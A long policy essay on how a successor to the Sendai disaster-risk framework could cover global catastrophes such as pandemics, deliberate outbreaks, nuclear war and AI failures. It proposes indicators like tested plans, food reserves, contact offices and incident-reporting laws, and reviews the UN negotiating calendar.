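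Some countries used disaster law to respond to Covid-19. India ordered its national lockdown in March 2020 under its Disaster Management Act of 2005, and South Africa governed for two years under a state of disaster. In both countries, disaster law supplied powers that health law lacked or provided less conveniently. This is a form of cooperation, but it is little evidence of whether disaster and health officials planned together. Cremer and Kemp also worry about this use of emergency law.

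In the United States, the health department led the federal response to COVID-19 at first, and FEMA took over in March 2020. The change made sense because FEMA had experience moving supplies and coordinating states, but the timing was bad. Staff had to work out who was in charge while hospitals were running short of masks.

These cases suggest that disaster agencies help health ministries most with law, logistics and coordination, and that the arrangement works less well when nobody has decided beforehand who leads. The Bangkok Principles had recommended cooperation in general terms four years earlier, but did not tell governments to specify in writing which office would be in charge on the first day of a pandemic.

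Coordination between states was worse. According to Sundaram and Mani, there was very little of it, and national and local governments managed most of the crisis. The WHO advised them but had no authority to direct them. Sundaram and Mani also cite researchers who blame the slow response to the first outbreak partly on the lack of a global warning system for infectious diseases. A disaster framework could help a little by connecting disease alerts to the national systems that already warn people about storms and floods, but it would not make governments act on the WHO's advice.

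### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

COVID-19 led to a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. It does not yet bind any country, although the WHO describes it as a legally binding instrument. Countries cannot sign it until they have agreed an annex on sharing pathogens, and it will take effect only after 60 of them have ratified it.

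Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, which companies need to develop vaccines, tests and treatments. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of what they produce in a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation, for distribution according to need. Developing countries want this guarantee because they waited a long time for vaccines during COVID-19. An older grievance dates from 2006 and 2007, when the international sharing of influenza samples broke down and the WHO had to set up a separate scheme for pandemic influenza.

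Negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two main proposals, a "federated" model from the African countries and a "hybrid" one from the European Union. Both include binding contracts and a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO. They differ on where samples and data should be kept, what terms should govern their use, and when a company starts to owe something in return. Countries also disagree about the contracts. More than 80 countries, many in Africa, submitted full draft terms in December 2025. The alternative is for the annex to set only minimum requirements and for the WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer later.

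Delegates had still not agreed on even basic terms in the autumn. The September draft defined a pathogen with pandemic potential as one that could spread from person to person in a sustained way and cause a pandemic emergency. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that delegates had not decided how to assess that risk, whether to list examples or whether to exclude influenza viruses. After another round in November, countries repeated their commitment to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Ratification will probably take a few more years, so the agreement could easily take effect around the same time as Sendai's successor.

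This record weakens the claim that health bodies are managing pandemics adequately. It also supports the diplomatic argument for keeping the two negotiations separate, because a dispute this difficult would heavily burden a disaster agreement. Sendai's successor should probably leave out samples, sequences and shares of vaccine.

The wider politics of health are also difficult, and countries have been divided even over a non-binding declaration on pandemics. The UN General Assembly had planned to adopt it by consensus in September 2026, but the United States and a few other countries objected. In the vote on 12 October, 153 countries supported the declaration and Argentina, Israel and the United States opposed it, according to a UN report carried by allAfrica.

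The July draft of that declaration, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), calls "coordination beyond the health sector" essential. But its paragraph on working across sectors singles out the WHO, financial institutions and public health organisations as partners, and does not mention disaster agencies. The draft also expresses concern about long school closures. Sendai's target D already covers disruption to education and other basic services, so disaster planners have good reason to work on keeping schools open or reopening them quickly, which no health treaty is likely to do.

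At the World Health Summit in October, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat pandemic preparedness as a national security asset (Sassmannshausen, 2026). This might well bring in more money, but it could also make governments more secretive about outbreaks and more inclined to keep vaccines for themselves, which the annex is meant to prevent.

An agreed lead agency would be the most useful link between the two systems. Under the successor framework, each country could be asked to record in advance which office leads when the WHO declares a pandemic emergency, and what the disaster agency will then do about transport, food and essential services. Each government could agree to this individually, without any change to the health regulations. The two systems could also share data, as the WHO already does with the UN's food agency and the World Organisation for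 Animal Health through a joint early warning system for diseases that pass between animals and people.

Countries would also have to practise. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' preparedness, found little evidence that most of them had tested important health capacities. If governments held regular exercises for global shocks, a pandemic scenario would show whether the named office could do the job.

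### A deliberate outbreak

If someone released a pathogen on purpose, the security system would have to find out who did it while the health system treated the sick. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states can consult each other and then complain to the Security Council. Russia used both procedures in 2022 to accuse Ukraine and the United States of breaking the treaty. The consultations ended without consensus, and the Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation, largely because the evidence was poor.

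The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, which no other UN body can do. But each of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and the accused state could be one of them or have one as an ally. The Council would also be a poor place to organise the response in the first weeks, when officials might not know whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs has coordinated work on an informal plan for this, the Bio-Emergency Management Framework. It sets out which organisation would do what in different kinds of deliberate attack, including attacks on animals and crops. The partners include the WHO, the UN's food agency, Interpol and the UN's humanitarian office. UNDRR is not among the partners that Sundaram and Mani list or the other bodies that the organisers consulted.

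There is a case for leaving global catastrophic risk out of the framework, because the humanitarian office, not UNDRR, coordinates relief. Sundaram and Mani also expect the response to a deliberate human pandemic to look much like the response to a natural one, with the WHO in the lead. But an attack on a staple crop would do most of its harm through food prices and shortages, possibly in countries far from the attack, and the WHO would have little to do with the response. National disaster agencies could usefully plan for such an attack.

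The obvious link is an exercise on a crop disease of unknown origin in which disaster agencies join the existing partners. Because the framework is informal, the disarmament office and its partners could probably agree to this themselves, although some parties to the weapons treaty might object if the exercise seemed to assign blame. Agreeing on roles in a sensitive area has a precedent, since the WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health both have written agreements to give technical support to the Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks.

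### After a nuclear war

Nuclear policy has the widest gap between prevention and recovery. Rhodes and Kemp list many treaties and organisations meant to prevent nuclear war or limit the number of weapons. These arrangements hardly deal with what people would need after an attack, apart from some general promises to help a state that has been attacked. The IAEA has conventions, guidance and networks of emergency responders for accidents, but it is unclear whether anyone could scale them up for a war.

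In December 2024 the General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, the first UN study of this kind since the 1980s. Its 21 members are examining the physical and social consequences, from the first days to decades later, including the effects on climate, farming, public health and the world economy, and are due to report in 2027. Russia, France and the United Kingdom, three of the five nuclear-armed permanent members of the Security Council, voted against setting up the panel.

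The report should arrive just as governments begin to discuss the next disaster framework. It would be valuable to disaster planners even if they never mentioned war, because estimates of how far harvests would fall under a darker sky could also be used for a very large eruption or an asteroid impact. Any government could use the published report without permission. But those three countries could object to a formal reference to it in the disaster agreement, citing the UN's definition of a hazard, which excludes armed conflict.

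The tasks that a disaster framework could take on fall into three groups:

- **Food:** the same reserves, alternative crops and trade agreements as for a volcanic winter.
- **Shelter:** plans for receiving very large numbers of displaced people, with clean water and basic health care.
- **Recovery:** ways to restart power, water, communications and payments when replacement parts are no longer available from abroad.

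None of these requires a government to take a position on deterrence or disarmament, or to reveal anything about its weapons. All three would also be useful after other disasters. However, a disaster framework could do very little for people in the cities that were hit. The chair of a 2013 meeting in Oslo, where governments and relief organisations discussed the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, concluded that no state or international body was likely to be able to help adequately even after a single detonation. A framework could do much more for people in countries that were not involved in the war but depended on imported food.

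Some peace campaigners will dislike such plans, because preparing for a nuclear war can make it look survivable. The British historian E. P. Thompson made this objection in 1980 in *Protest and Survive*, a pamphlet answering the government's civil defence booklet, *Protect and Survive*. His objection was reasonable against a nuclear-armed government that told its citizens to shelter under doors and tables, but it is much weaker against a country with no nuclear weapons that stores grain in case other countries go to war.

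The UN system already has a joint plan for radiation emergencies, which sets out each international organisation's responsibilities. The IAEA maintains the plan, and the organisations test it in exercises with member states. UNDRR could propose a similar plan for a sudden fall in world food production, with the UN's food agencies in the lead. The heads of those agencies and the governments that fund them would have to agree. Unlike the Emergency Platform, this plan would give the Secretary-General no new authority.

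### What a disaster office could add on AI

Institutions for AI are newer and have fewer powers. Sundaram and Mani cite a review by Maas and Villalobos that sorts proposals for international AI institutions into seven types. These would build scientific consensus, build political consensus, coordinate regulation, enforce limits, respond to emergencies, run joint research, or share the benefits of AI. The UN has so far built institutions of the first two types.

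In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and produce an annual summary report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Governments and others discuss the findings at the Dialogue, which produces a summary by the co-chairs rather than a decision. Its first meeting was scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Neither body's mandate covers military uses of AI.

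The two most important governments, the United States and China, have a separate arrangement. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel comes closest to the emergency function in Maas and Villalobos's list. It could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which no disaster agreement could do. But it connects only two countries, and an AI system that damaged networks around the world would affect many others.

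A disaster office could not usefully advise on whether an AI model is safe to release or whether companies should slow down. AI specialists, regulators and the governments of the countries where the companies are based have to decide that, so the fourth view is right about preventing AI disasters. It is less convincing about handling the consequences, because national disaster agencies would be among the first to respond if an AI system disabled power grids or payment systems, whether or not the next framework mentioned AI.

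The simplest way to link the disaster framework to the AI panel is through the panel's yearly report. A fifteen-year agreement that described AI risks in any detail would go out of date, probably within months. Sendai's successor could instead ask governments to take the panel's latest findings into account when they update their national risk assessments. The countries negotiating the agreement would have to consent, but the panel's mandate would not have to change. The hazard catalogue is a precedent for adding new science to a fixed agreement.

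The panel's findings will not help much in an emergency, when a country needs to know within hours that something has gone wrong elsewhere. The asteroid network is a poor model for such warnings about AI, because there is no agreed measure of danger from an AI system comparable to the chance of an impact, and companies and governments may have strong reasons to keep an incident quiet.

Nuclear accidents are a better comparison for AI. The Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, and by September countries had negotiated a convention that requires a state to give early notice of an accident if radiation could cross its borders. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined, despite the Cold War. A similar duty for AI would need its own treaty and the agreement of the countries where the largest developers work, above all the United States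 and China.

A voluntary disaster framework could not impose that duty, but it could make a warning more useful. A contact office for global shocks in each country could receive the warning at any hour, and could rehearse with hospitals, water companies and banks how to keep working for several weeks without their usual networks. Governments could start before agreeing on how to regulate AI, and most of the preparation would also help after a solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack.

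## Targets and indicators for disasters that may never have happened

If governments promised to keep a contact office for global shocks, or to rehearse for a power cut lasting weeks, other countries would want to know whether they had done it. Under the Sendai Framework, such checks rely on each government's own reports. Most of the indicators measure harm, so they work badly for a disaster that may come once in a thousand years or never.

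Outcome indicators measure harm that has already happened, such as deaths per 100,000 people, while capacity indicators measure what a country has put in place beforehand, such as a tested plan or a warning system. Of the 38 indicators in the 2016 UN General Assembly report, 22 are outcome indicators, covering deaths, people affected, economic losses, and damage to infrastructure and services. The other 16 cover strategies, international support and early warning. A successor framework that measured preparation for a catastrophe would therefore extend a type of indicator Sendai already has.

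### How governments report

In each country, a focal point gathers figures from ministries and enters them in the Sendai Framework Monitor. The measure for target A is the number of dead and missing people per 100,000 population. Because the target's later period, 2020–2030, is not over, UNDRR compares 2005–2014 with the latest ten years.

Governments decide for themselves which infrastructure and services to count, and they may use national methods of calculation. The experts who chose the indicators wanted every country to be able to use them. They left out some that had internationally recognised methods because a significant number of countries did not collect the data. The same test would rule out several obvious measures of readiness for a catastrophe.

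As of April 2026, the latest results in UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Monitor data and analytics* show that 176 countries had reported on the targets by October 2025, but only 87 had reported on all seven.

| Target | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| A: deaths and missing people per 100,000 a year, without COVID-19 | 2.12 (2005–2014) | 0.75 (2016–2025) |
| B: people affected per 100,000 a year, without COVID-19 | 1,227 (2005–2014) | 2,449 (2016–2025) |
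| C: direct economic losses | No baseline given | Over 0.3% of reporting countries' GDP (2016–2025) |
| D: damaged or destroyed infrastructure | No baseline given | About 93,000 units and facilities a year |
| E: countries with a national strategy | 56 (2015) | 151 (2026) |
| F: recorded financial support | No baseline given | Under $1 billion (2025) |
| G: countries with multi-hazard warning systems | 55 (2015) | 128 (2026) |

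UNDRR's figure of 93,000 for target D is almost certainly an annual average, although the wording suggests a ten-year total. The same page gives more than 37,000 a year for the least developed countries alone, which would exceed 93,000 within three years.

Deaths from ordinary disasters have probably fallen, but it is uncertain by how much. In 2023 the UN put its 2005–2014 baseline at 1.77 deaths per 100,000 people. It revised this to 1.62 in 2024 and 2.12 in 2026, presumably because countries added or corrected old records. The fall to 0.75 is 65% from the 2026 baseline, but would be 54% from the 2024 one. The rate also leaves out a large part of the world. UNDRR's average of 37,900 deaths a year, at a rate of 0.75, implies a population of about 5 billion, but the world's population averaged nearly 8 billion over the same period.

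Other figures have changed even more. The midterm review put direct economic losses at about 1% of reporting countries' GDP, three times the current figure. For target F, countries reported receiving $3.5 billion in aid for 2022, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* (2024). The 2025 figure doesn't show that support has collapsed, because the same report describes data on this target as a significant challenge. If governments have this much trouble counting floods and aid payments, a successor framework should include only simple measures for less familiar risks.

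### Where the COVID-19 deaths went

COVID-19 is the best available test of how this system handles a very large disaster, and the UN at first tried to include it. WHO and UNDRR prepared guidance for the 2021 reporting round. Countries were to enter COVID-19 deaths under the indicator for disaster deaths, cases under the indicator for injured or ill people, and disrupted health services under target D. WHO and UNDRR also trained more than 150 people in three webinars. Their main message was that the office in charge of Sendai reporting had to coordinate with the health ministry.

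Early results from UNDRR staff in *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2022* (UN Statistics Division, 2022) showed that 80 countries had reported 297,540 disaster deaths for 2020. UNDRR estimated that at least 80% were from COVID-19. That was more than all the disaster deaths reported for the previous five years. The staff concluded that the pandemic had put the goal of reducing disaster mortality "beyond reach".

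The United Nations' *Main findings and recommendations of the midterm review* (2023) gives higher figures. By then, 37 countries had reported 599,239 COVID-19 deaths for 2020, still less than a third of the WHO's 1.9 million. Yet the review also gives a rate of 0.84 disaster deaths per 100,000 people a year for 2012–2021, which cannot include them. Its average for 2015–2021 comes to about 300,000 deaths over seven years, half the COVID-19 deaths those countries reported for 2020 alone. UNDRR now labels its results for targets A and B "excluding COVID-19".

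If pandemic deaths were counted, disaster mortality would have risen from the baseline instead of falling. The WHO's figures for 2020 and 2021 add up to 5.4 million deaths, or roughly 7 per 100,000 a year when averaged over ten years and a world population of about 7.5 billion. Including them would raise the rate for 2012–2021 from 0.84 to about 8, more than four times the baseline. Africa Renewal's *Cascading global crises threatening human survival* gives 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, including deaths indirectly caused by the pandemic. Using that figure would add about 20 per 100,000 a year instead of 7.

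The effect on the target's later period, 2020–2030, is just as large. The 5.4 million deaths alone would average about 6 per 100,000 people a year, well above any baseline the UN has published, so governments would miss target A even if nobody died in any other disaster.

A technical note in the United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2023) comes closest to an official reason for excluding COVID-19 deaths. It describes large catastrophes as "important outliers" and recommends that countries report by event, so that analysts can include or exclude them. UNDRR has apparently used this option, and there are good statistical reasons to do so. Only 37 countries reported COVID-19 deaths, so a total that included them would mostly reflect which governments reported. One enormous event would also hide whether better flood and cyclone warnings were saving lives.

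However, the exclusion is hard to reconcile with target A's formal scope, which includes pandemics. It is also unclear whether UNDRR treats the earlier decade the same way. In 2008 alone, Cyclone Nargis killed about 138,000 people in Myanmar and an earthquake in Sichuan killed almost 90,000. If those deaths are in the baseline, part of the reported improvement comes from excluding the worst disasters only from the later decade.

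The headline result is currently a 65% fall in disaster deaths, measured over a decade that included one of the deadliest pandemics in a hundred years. UNDRR could deal with most of this problem by publishing the rate with and without outliers and filling gaps in the COVID-19 figures with WHO data.

### A worked example

Rarer catastrophes create a different problem, because there may be no deaths to include or exclude. In a purely hypothetical case, a catastrophe that would kill 10% of humanity, or 10,000 people per 100,000, has a 1% chance of happening each decade. The expected toll is 100 deaths per 100,000 people per decade, or 10 per year, which is about twelve times the 0.84 that the UN reported for 2012–2021. Yet the indicator would record no deaths from this risk in 99 decades out of 100.

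Suppose governments halved the risk. The expected toll would fall by 5 per 100,000 a year, about six times the reported rate, but the chance of recording no such catastrophe over a fifteen-year agreement would rise only from 98.5% to 99.3%. Nobody could tell from the death figures whether the policy had worked. A government that abandoned its preparations would save money and look just as good in those figures as one that kept them up.

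Even if the catastrophe happened, the indicator might miss many of the deaths. Under the UN's metadata, it counts people who died during a disaster or directly after it, as a direct result of the hazardous event, so it might not include someone who starved on another continent two years after a volcanic eruption. The monitor also depends on working ministries in each country to collect and submit the numbers.

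Outcome indicators can still show how well a country copes with smaller events that strain the same systems. Deaths in a regional epidemic, for example, partly reflect how well disease surveillance and hospitals work. Target D records the number of disruptions to basic services, but not how long they last or how many people they affect. If countries recorded both, planners could see whether hospitals, water and power were coming back faster after storms, and that speed would matter in almost any catastrophe.

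Models can partly make up for missing loss records when a hazard occurs at a fairly stable rate. In its 2015 Global Assessment Report, UNDRR estimated that earthquakes, tsunamis, cyclones and floods would cause average losses of $314 billion a year to buildings and infrastructure, including losses from events too rare to appear in recent records. Researchers could attempt a similar estimate for very large eruptions if they added a model of harvests and food trade. Neither this method nor a longer planning horizon would help much with engineered pathogens or advanced AI.

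### Plans that exist on paper

Capacity indicators can be measured before a disaster happens, but a country can have a plan that would not work. Governments have reported on their strategies and warning systems under targets E and G for years, and their reports give some idea of how common such plans are.

According to the UN Statistics Division, 123 countries had a national strategy at the end of 2021, but only 61 of those strategies were substantially or comprehensively aligned with the Sendai Framework. More countries have adopted strategies since then, but in 2024 the United Nations still wanted "considerable improvements" in how governments carried them out. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* again reports gaps in financing and implementation.

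Target G has similar problems. Of the 128 countries with a multi-hazard warning system, 62 rated their system's effectiveness as limited to moderate. It is partly encouraging that so many governments were willing to give themselves a mediocre mark. This suggests that governments answer graded questions more honestly than yes-or-no ones, and that negotiators should avoid indicators that merely count documents.

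The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second for preparedness, but both then had higher death rates from COVID-19 than many countries ranked far below them. Ledesma and colleagues (*BMJ Global Health*, 2023) found that higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality after adjusting for age and under-reporting, although the United States remained an outlier. Measures of capacity therefore seem to be somewhat informative, but they can't predict whether a government will use that capacity.

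### Six possible measures

Cernev asked for the next agreement's targets and data to cover global catastrophic risk, but proposed no indicators. Six candidates are below. Five adapt a published proposal or an existing law, though their exact wording and all their numbers are illustrative. The other, on a food reserve, is entirely illustrative.

| Measure | Definition | Data source | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
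| Risk assessment | In the past five years, the government has published a national assessment with a scenario that kills at least 1% of the population or stops most imports for a year | The published assessment | Adapted from the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act |
| Tested plan | In the past three years, ministries have rehearsed three months without food imports or two weeks without grid power, and recorded the faults they found and fixed | Exercise reports, checked by the national auditor | Adapted from Stauffer and colleagues' call for periodic tests |
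| Food reserve | Days for which the country could feed everyone a minimum diet with no imports and half a normal harvest | Agriculture ministry and statistical office | Illustration |
| Cross-border exercise | In the past three years, the country has rehearsed a global shock with governments on at least two other continents | The organising body | Adapted from *Our Common Agenda* |
| Contact office | A national office answers an unannounced call from abroad within an hour | The caller's log | Adapted from *Our Common Agenda*; the test call is an illustration |
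| Incident reporting | The law requires laboratories and AI developers to report serious incidents by a deadline, and an authority publishes a yearly summary | The law and the summary | Adapted from existing laws |

### Assessments and plans

The United States provides the closest precedent for a catastrophic risk assessment. Its 2022 Act requires an assessment every ten years, a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe, and an exercise to test the strategy. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, the first of these assessments, describes the causes and possible consequences of six hazards and considers whether each risk is likely to change over the next decade. It estimates likelihood and consequences only where feasible.

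A global indicator should not require a probability for every hazard, because governments would have to invent one for AI. A written scenario that describes the consequences is enough for planning how to feed people or keep water running.

The American experience also suggests that such assessments will be late and may have little effect. The Act allowed one year for the first assessment, but the Department of Homeland Security published it in late October 2024, nearly two years after the Act passed (Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). Publishing it did not commit any agency to reducing the risks.

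Many other countries already assess national risks, but mostly on a smaller scale. In the United Kingdom's 2023 National Risk Register, the highest level of impact, "catastrophic", begins at just over 1,000 deaths. The register's pandemic scenario involves up to 840,000 deaths, or a little over 1% of the population, which is about an eighth of the 10% anchor for a global catastrophe.

A government could easily meet a loosely worded indicator by relabelling a scenario it already had, so the definition needs a number, although negotiators avoided numbers in most of Sendai's targets. The table's 1% threshold is lower than the 10% anchor so that officials can build on scenarios they find believable. The threshold would not prevent a government from paying a consultant to write a scenario that no ministry reads.

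Testing a plan is a better check because officials have to use it. In 2014, Switzerland held a national exercise that combined a long power shortage with an influenza pandemic. The combination was useful because hospitals that could handle either problem alone might fail facing both. Countries with little money could start with a one-day discussion among the ministries involved.

Organisers can easily rig an exercise by warning everyone in advance, choosing a mild scenario or stopping before anything fails. Even an exercise run honestly may change nothing. The United Kingdom found serious weaknesses in its preparations when it rehearsed for an influenza pandemic in 2016 (Exercise Cygnus), but by June 2020 it had carried out fewer than half of the resulting recommendations.

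An indicator should record how many of the faults found in exercises a country has fixed, as well as how many exercises it has held. Governments will not want to publish the weak points of their power grids, but a national auditor could read the confidential report on each exercise and release only the totals. Organisers might then look for trivial faults that are easy to fix, so the auditor would have to judge whether the important ones were on the list.

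### Food reserves

Switzerland requires companies to hold stocks of staple foods that cover about three to four months of normal demand. Finland keeps at least six months' worth of grain. Both reserves were designed for war or interrupted trade and would not last through several bad harvests in a row, but they would give a government time to ration food, plant different crops and move grain from animal feed to people.

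Days of food is a better indicator than tonnes in storage because it accounts for a country's population and what it can still grow. It also counts food that the country could redirect to people. More than a third of the world's grain goes to animals, so a country with a large livestock industry may have more spare calories than it has in storage.

The calculation leaves room for flattering assumptions about harvests, diets and how quickly farmers would give up their feed. Official reports of the stocks may also be wrong. In China, which has some of the world's largest reserves, investigators have caught managers passing off old grain as newly bought. Statistical offices could agree on standard assumptions, and inspectors could visit a random sample of stores.

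A more serious objection than cheating is that if many countries tried to raise their food-reserve scores at the same time, they would push up grain prices and harm the poorest importers. Sendai's successor should probably make this measure optional, or let groups of neighbouring countries report a shared reserve. It should also let governments build stocks slowly, in years when food is cheap.

### Exercises abroad and a telephone call

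International organisations already run large exercises for single hazards. In April 2025 the WHO and more than 15 countries rehearsed the response to an imaginary virus. Two months later, more than 75 countries took part in an International Atomic Energy Agency exercise that simulated an accident at a Romanian nuclear power station. Rehearsing a loss of food trade or communications would need different participants, including ministries of trade and finance.

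The organising body would have a list of participants, so a country could not falsely claim to have joined, but it could still send one junior official to watch. Counting only countries whose ministers or senior officials had to make decisions would help, though organisers might be reluctant to tell a member state that its delegation did not qualify. This measure is worth having mainly because it is cheap and reveals practical problems, such as two countries relying on the same supplier.

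The contact office is probably the hardest of the six to fake, because someone in another country checks it. The IAEA already tests whether governments' contact points for radiation emergencies respond. Under a successor framework, UNDRR or a group of volunteer countries could call each national office twice a year, including at night and on public holidays. This would measure response time instead of relying on a government's opinion of its own readiness.

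The test covers only a small part of what a country needs. An operator might answer within a minute but have no authority to wake a minister. The caller could ask for a specific action, such as a reply from the health or energy ministry within six hours. This would reveal more, though it would also annoy some ministries.

### Reporting AI and laboratory incidents

Preparing to cope with a disaster is of limited use when most of the protection has to come from preventing it. For AI and dangerous pathogens, early reports of accidents and near misses might help regulators correct a problem before it causes many deaths. Canada already requires licensed laboratories to report incidents involving dangerous pathogens and publishes yearly figures.

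Incident-reporting rules for AI are newer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The European Union also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

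The Californian reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with earthquakes and wildfires. This is a useful precedent for Sendai's successor because it shows that a disaster agency can receive warnings about AI without having to decide which models are safe to release. The office will also publish anonymised yearly summaries, so outsiders can see whether companies are reporting anything.

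The weak point is how laws define an incident. Under the Californian law, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that contain what it has learned) is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company could have its most dangerous model stolen and have no duty to report the theft until someone was hurt or killed. A government could also set the reporting threshold so high that its system never receives a report, and still receive the full score.

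The number of reported incidents would be a poor measure of safety. A country with honest laboratories and an active regulator may report hundreds, while one that punishes people for reporting them reports none. If countries were praised for low counts, people would stop reporting. The indicator should leave out the count and record whether a duty to report exists and whether the authority publishes what it learns.

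AI reporting would probably fail the 2016 experts' requirement that all countries be able to use an indicator, since few countries have companies that develop the most advanced models. Laboratory reporting comes closer to meeting it, because most countries have laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A successor framework could make laboratory reporting the global measure and add AI reporting for countries where these AI companies operate. Reports from only a handful of governments would cover most of those companies.

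### Room in the new statistics framework

These measures would be easier to introduce if countries already had a common way of recording them. In March 2026 the UN Statistical Commission endorsed the Global Disaster-Related Statistics Framework, which is the first comprehensive international standard for such data, according to UNDRR's *UN endorses Global Framework to strengthen disaster-related statistics* (2026). UN and national experts had been developing it since 2019.

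The UN Statistical Commission's draft, *The Global Disaster-Related Statistics Framework (G-DRSF)* (2026), covers more than damage. It has sections on exposure, vulnerability and coping capacity, and a chapter on spending to reduce disaster risk. UNDRR says in its *FAQs on the Global Disaster-Related Statistics Framework (G-DRSF)* that these statistics help with planning and prevention "even in years with no disasters", as statistics for rare catastrophes must.

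Food reserves would fit most easily, because the framework measures coping capacity in physical or monetary units. Spending on stocks and exercises could go into the expenditure accounts, but only if its primary purpose was to reduce disaster risk. A grain reserve held mainly to steady prices might not qualify, even though it would feed people just as well. The accounts record money after governments have spent it, so governments could not gain credit for budgets they announced and then cut. Exercise quality and reporting laws are harder to express as quantities and would probably need a separate questionnaire.

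National statistical offices would lead on standards and quality checks, which should reduce the temptation for disaster agencies to assess their own performance. However, the framework does not settle how to count deaths and losses from a long catastrophe. It requires losses from a slow disaster to be attributable to a specific event, and it treats long-term processes without clear boundaries as risk factors. Statisticians would have to decide in advance whether to count losses from a famine that followed an eruption on another continent as losses from the eruption.

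The framework creates no new indicators or reporting duties, and each country decides how much of it to use. It could include some data on readiness for catastrophes, but no country would have to collect them. A few governments could begin collecting them before the next agreement. According to the United Nations, countries already use custom targets and indicators alongside the 38 global ones. If ten or twenty countries tried the contact call and the tested plan before 2030, negotiators would know what each cost, which questions governments could answer, and where they had cheated.

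## What governments are likely to accept

Trials like these would feed into a negotiation that governments have not yet set up. The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on disaster risk reduction did not give anyone a mandate to prepare Sendai's successor. The Assembly takes up the subject every autumn, and it adopted its resolutions on 19 December in 2024 and 15 December in 2025. The next should therefore come in December 2026, and it could include a mandate.

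### The calendar

IRDR expects government-led talks to start in 2027 and thinks any new framework will need broad political consensus. Its meeting notice, *Leveraging science and technology for the post-2030 UN Agenda*, also gives 2027 as the start of the UN's design work. This expectation is well informed but is not a UN decision.

The timetable for Sendai suggests how much time governments need. In December 2011, 39 months before the Sendai conference, the Assembly asked the UN's disaster office to begin work on a successor to the Hyogo Framework. A year later it accepted Japan's offer to host, and in December 2013 it fixed the dates and created a preparatory committee, which met twice in Geneva in 2014. The same lead time before March 2030 would start in December 2026. A mandate in December 2027 would still leave enough time to negotiate, because delegates did most of the bargaining over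 Sendai in its last eight months. But it would leave less time for regional consultations, when newcomers have the best chance of getting an idea into the first draft. UNDRR has already scheduled one regional meeting, its platform for Europe and Central Asia, for 25–27 May 2027 in Romania.

Talks on what follows the Sustainable Development Goals should formally open at the General Assembly in autumn 2027, according to Koehler and Mbengue (2026) in *Towards a Human rights-Centred, Transformative Agenda Beyond 2030*. Informal discussions have already begun in the G20, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the European Union. Mbengue (2026), in *Beyond 2030*, questions whether a new development agenda is feasible, given geopolitical tension, rising military spending and pressure on aid.

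The order in which governments negotiate the disaster agreement and the development agenda could matter a good deal. In 2015 they adopted Sendai in March, the development goals in September and the Paris climate agreement in December. Delegates at Sendai knew that any concession on money could be quoted back at them later in the year, so they were cautious. If the disaster agreement comes first again, delegates will probably be cautious again. If it comes last, governments may fold it into the development agenda, where a clause on global catastrophe would compete with poverty, health and education.

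A third negotiation, to write a binding treaty on protecting people in disasters, starts sooner. Governments will meet in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027, with two more weeks in August if they need them. The draft articles include a duty to reduce disaster risk. The United States has asked for clarification of this duty and objected that parts of the draft suggest new legal obligations. If the duty survives, lawyers may use Sendai's successor to interpret it, and governments would then be warier of even the successor's voluntary wording.

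In the same statement, the United States agrees that outside help should ordinarily require the affected state's consent, but wants an exception for cases where a government has collapsed and nobody can find the appropriate authorities. Few other official comments on disaster law cover a situation that extreme.

### Resolution 80/137 and the vote against it

The General Assembly adopted its 2025 text, resolution 80/137, by 181 votes to 1 with no abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*). The text came from the Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions (United Nations, *Report of the Second Committee*, 2025). In much of it, governments repeat Sendai's aims of preventing new risk and reducing exposure and vulnerability. But they also call for a better understanding of the risks from fast-changing systems, "including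 advancements in artificial intelligence".

Nearly every government has accepted, in a disaster resolution, that AI can be a source of risk. Iraq tabled the resolution for the G77 and China, the bloc most critical of the Emergency Platform. Developing countries evidently don't object to mentioning AI when the text gives nobody new powers.

Still, the commitment is weak. A government can study a risk without preparing for it. Delegates also vote on a resolution as a whole, and hardly any would reject pages on floods and early warning because of a few words about AI. The wording does not mention catastrophe either, so a delegate could have had in mind a faulty flood forecast or a chatbot that spreads rumours after an earthquake.

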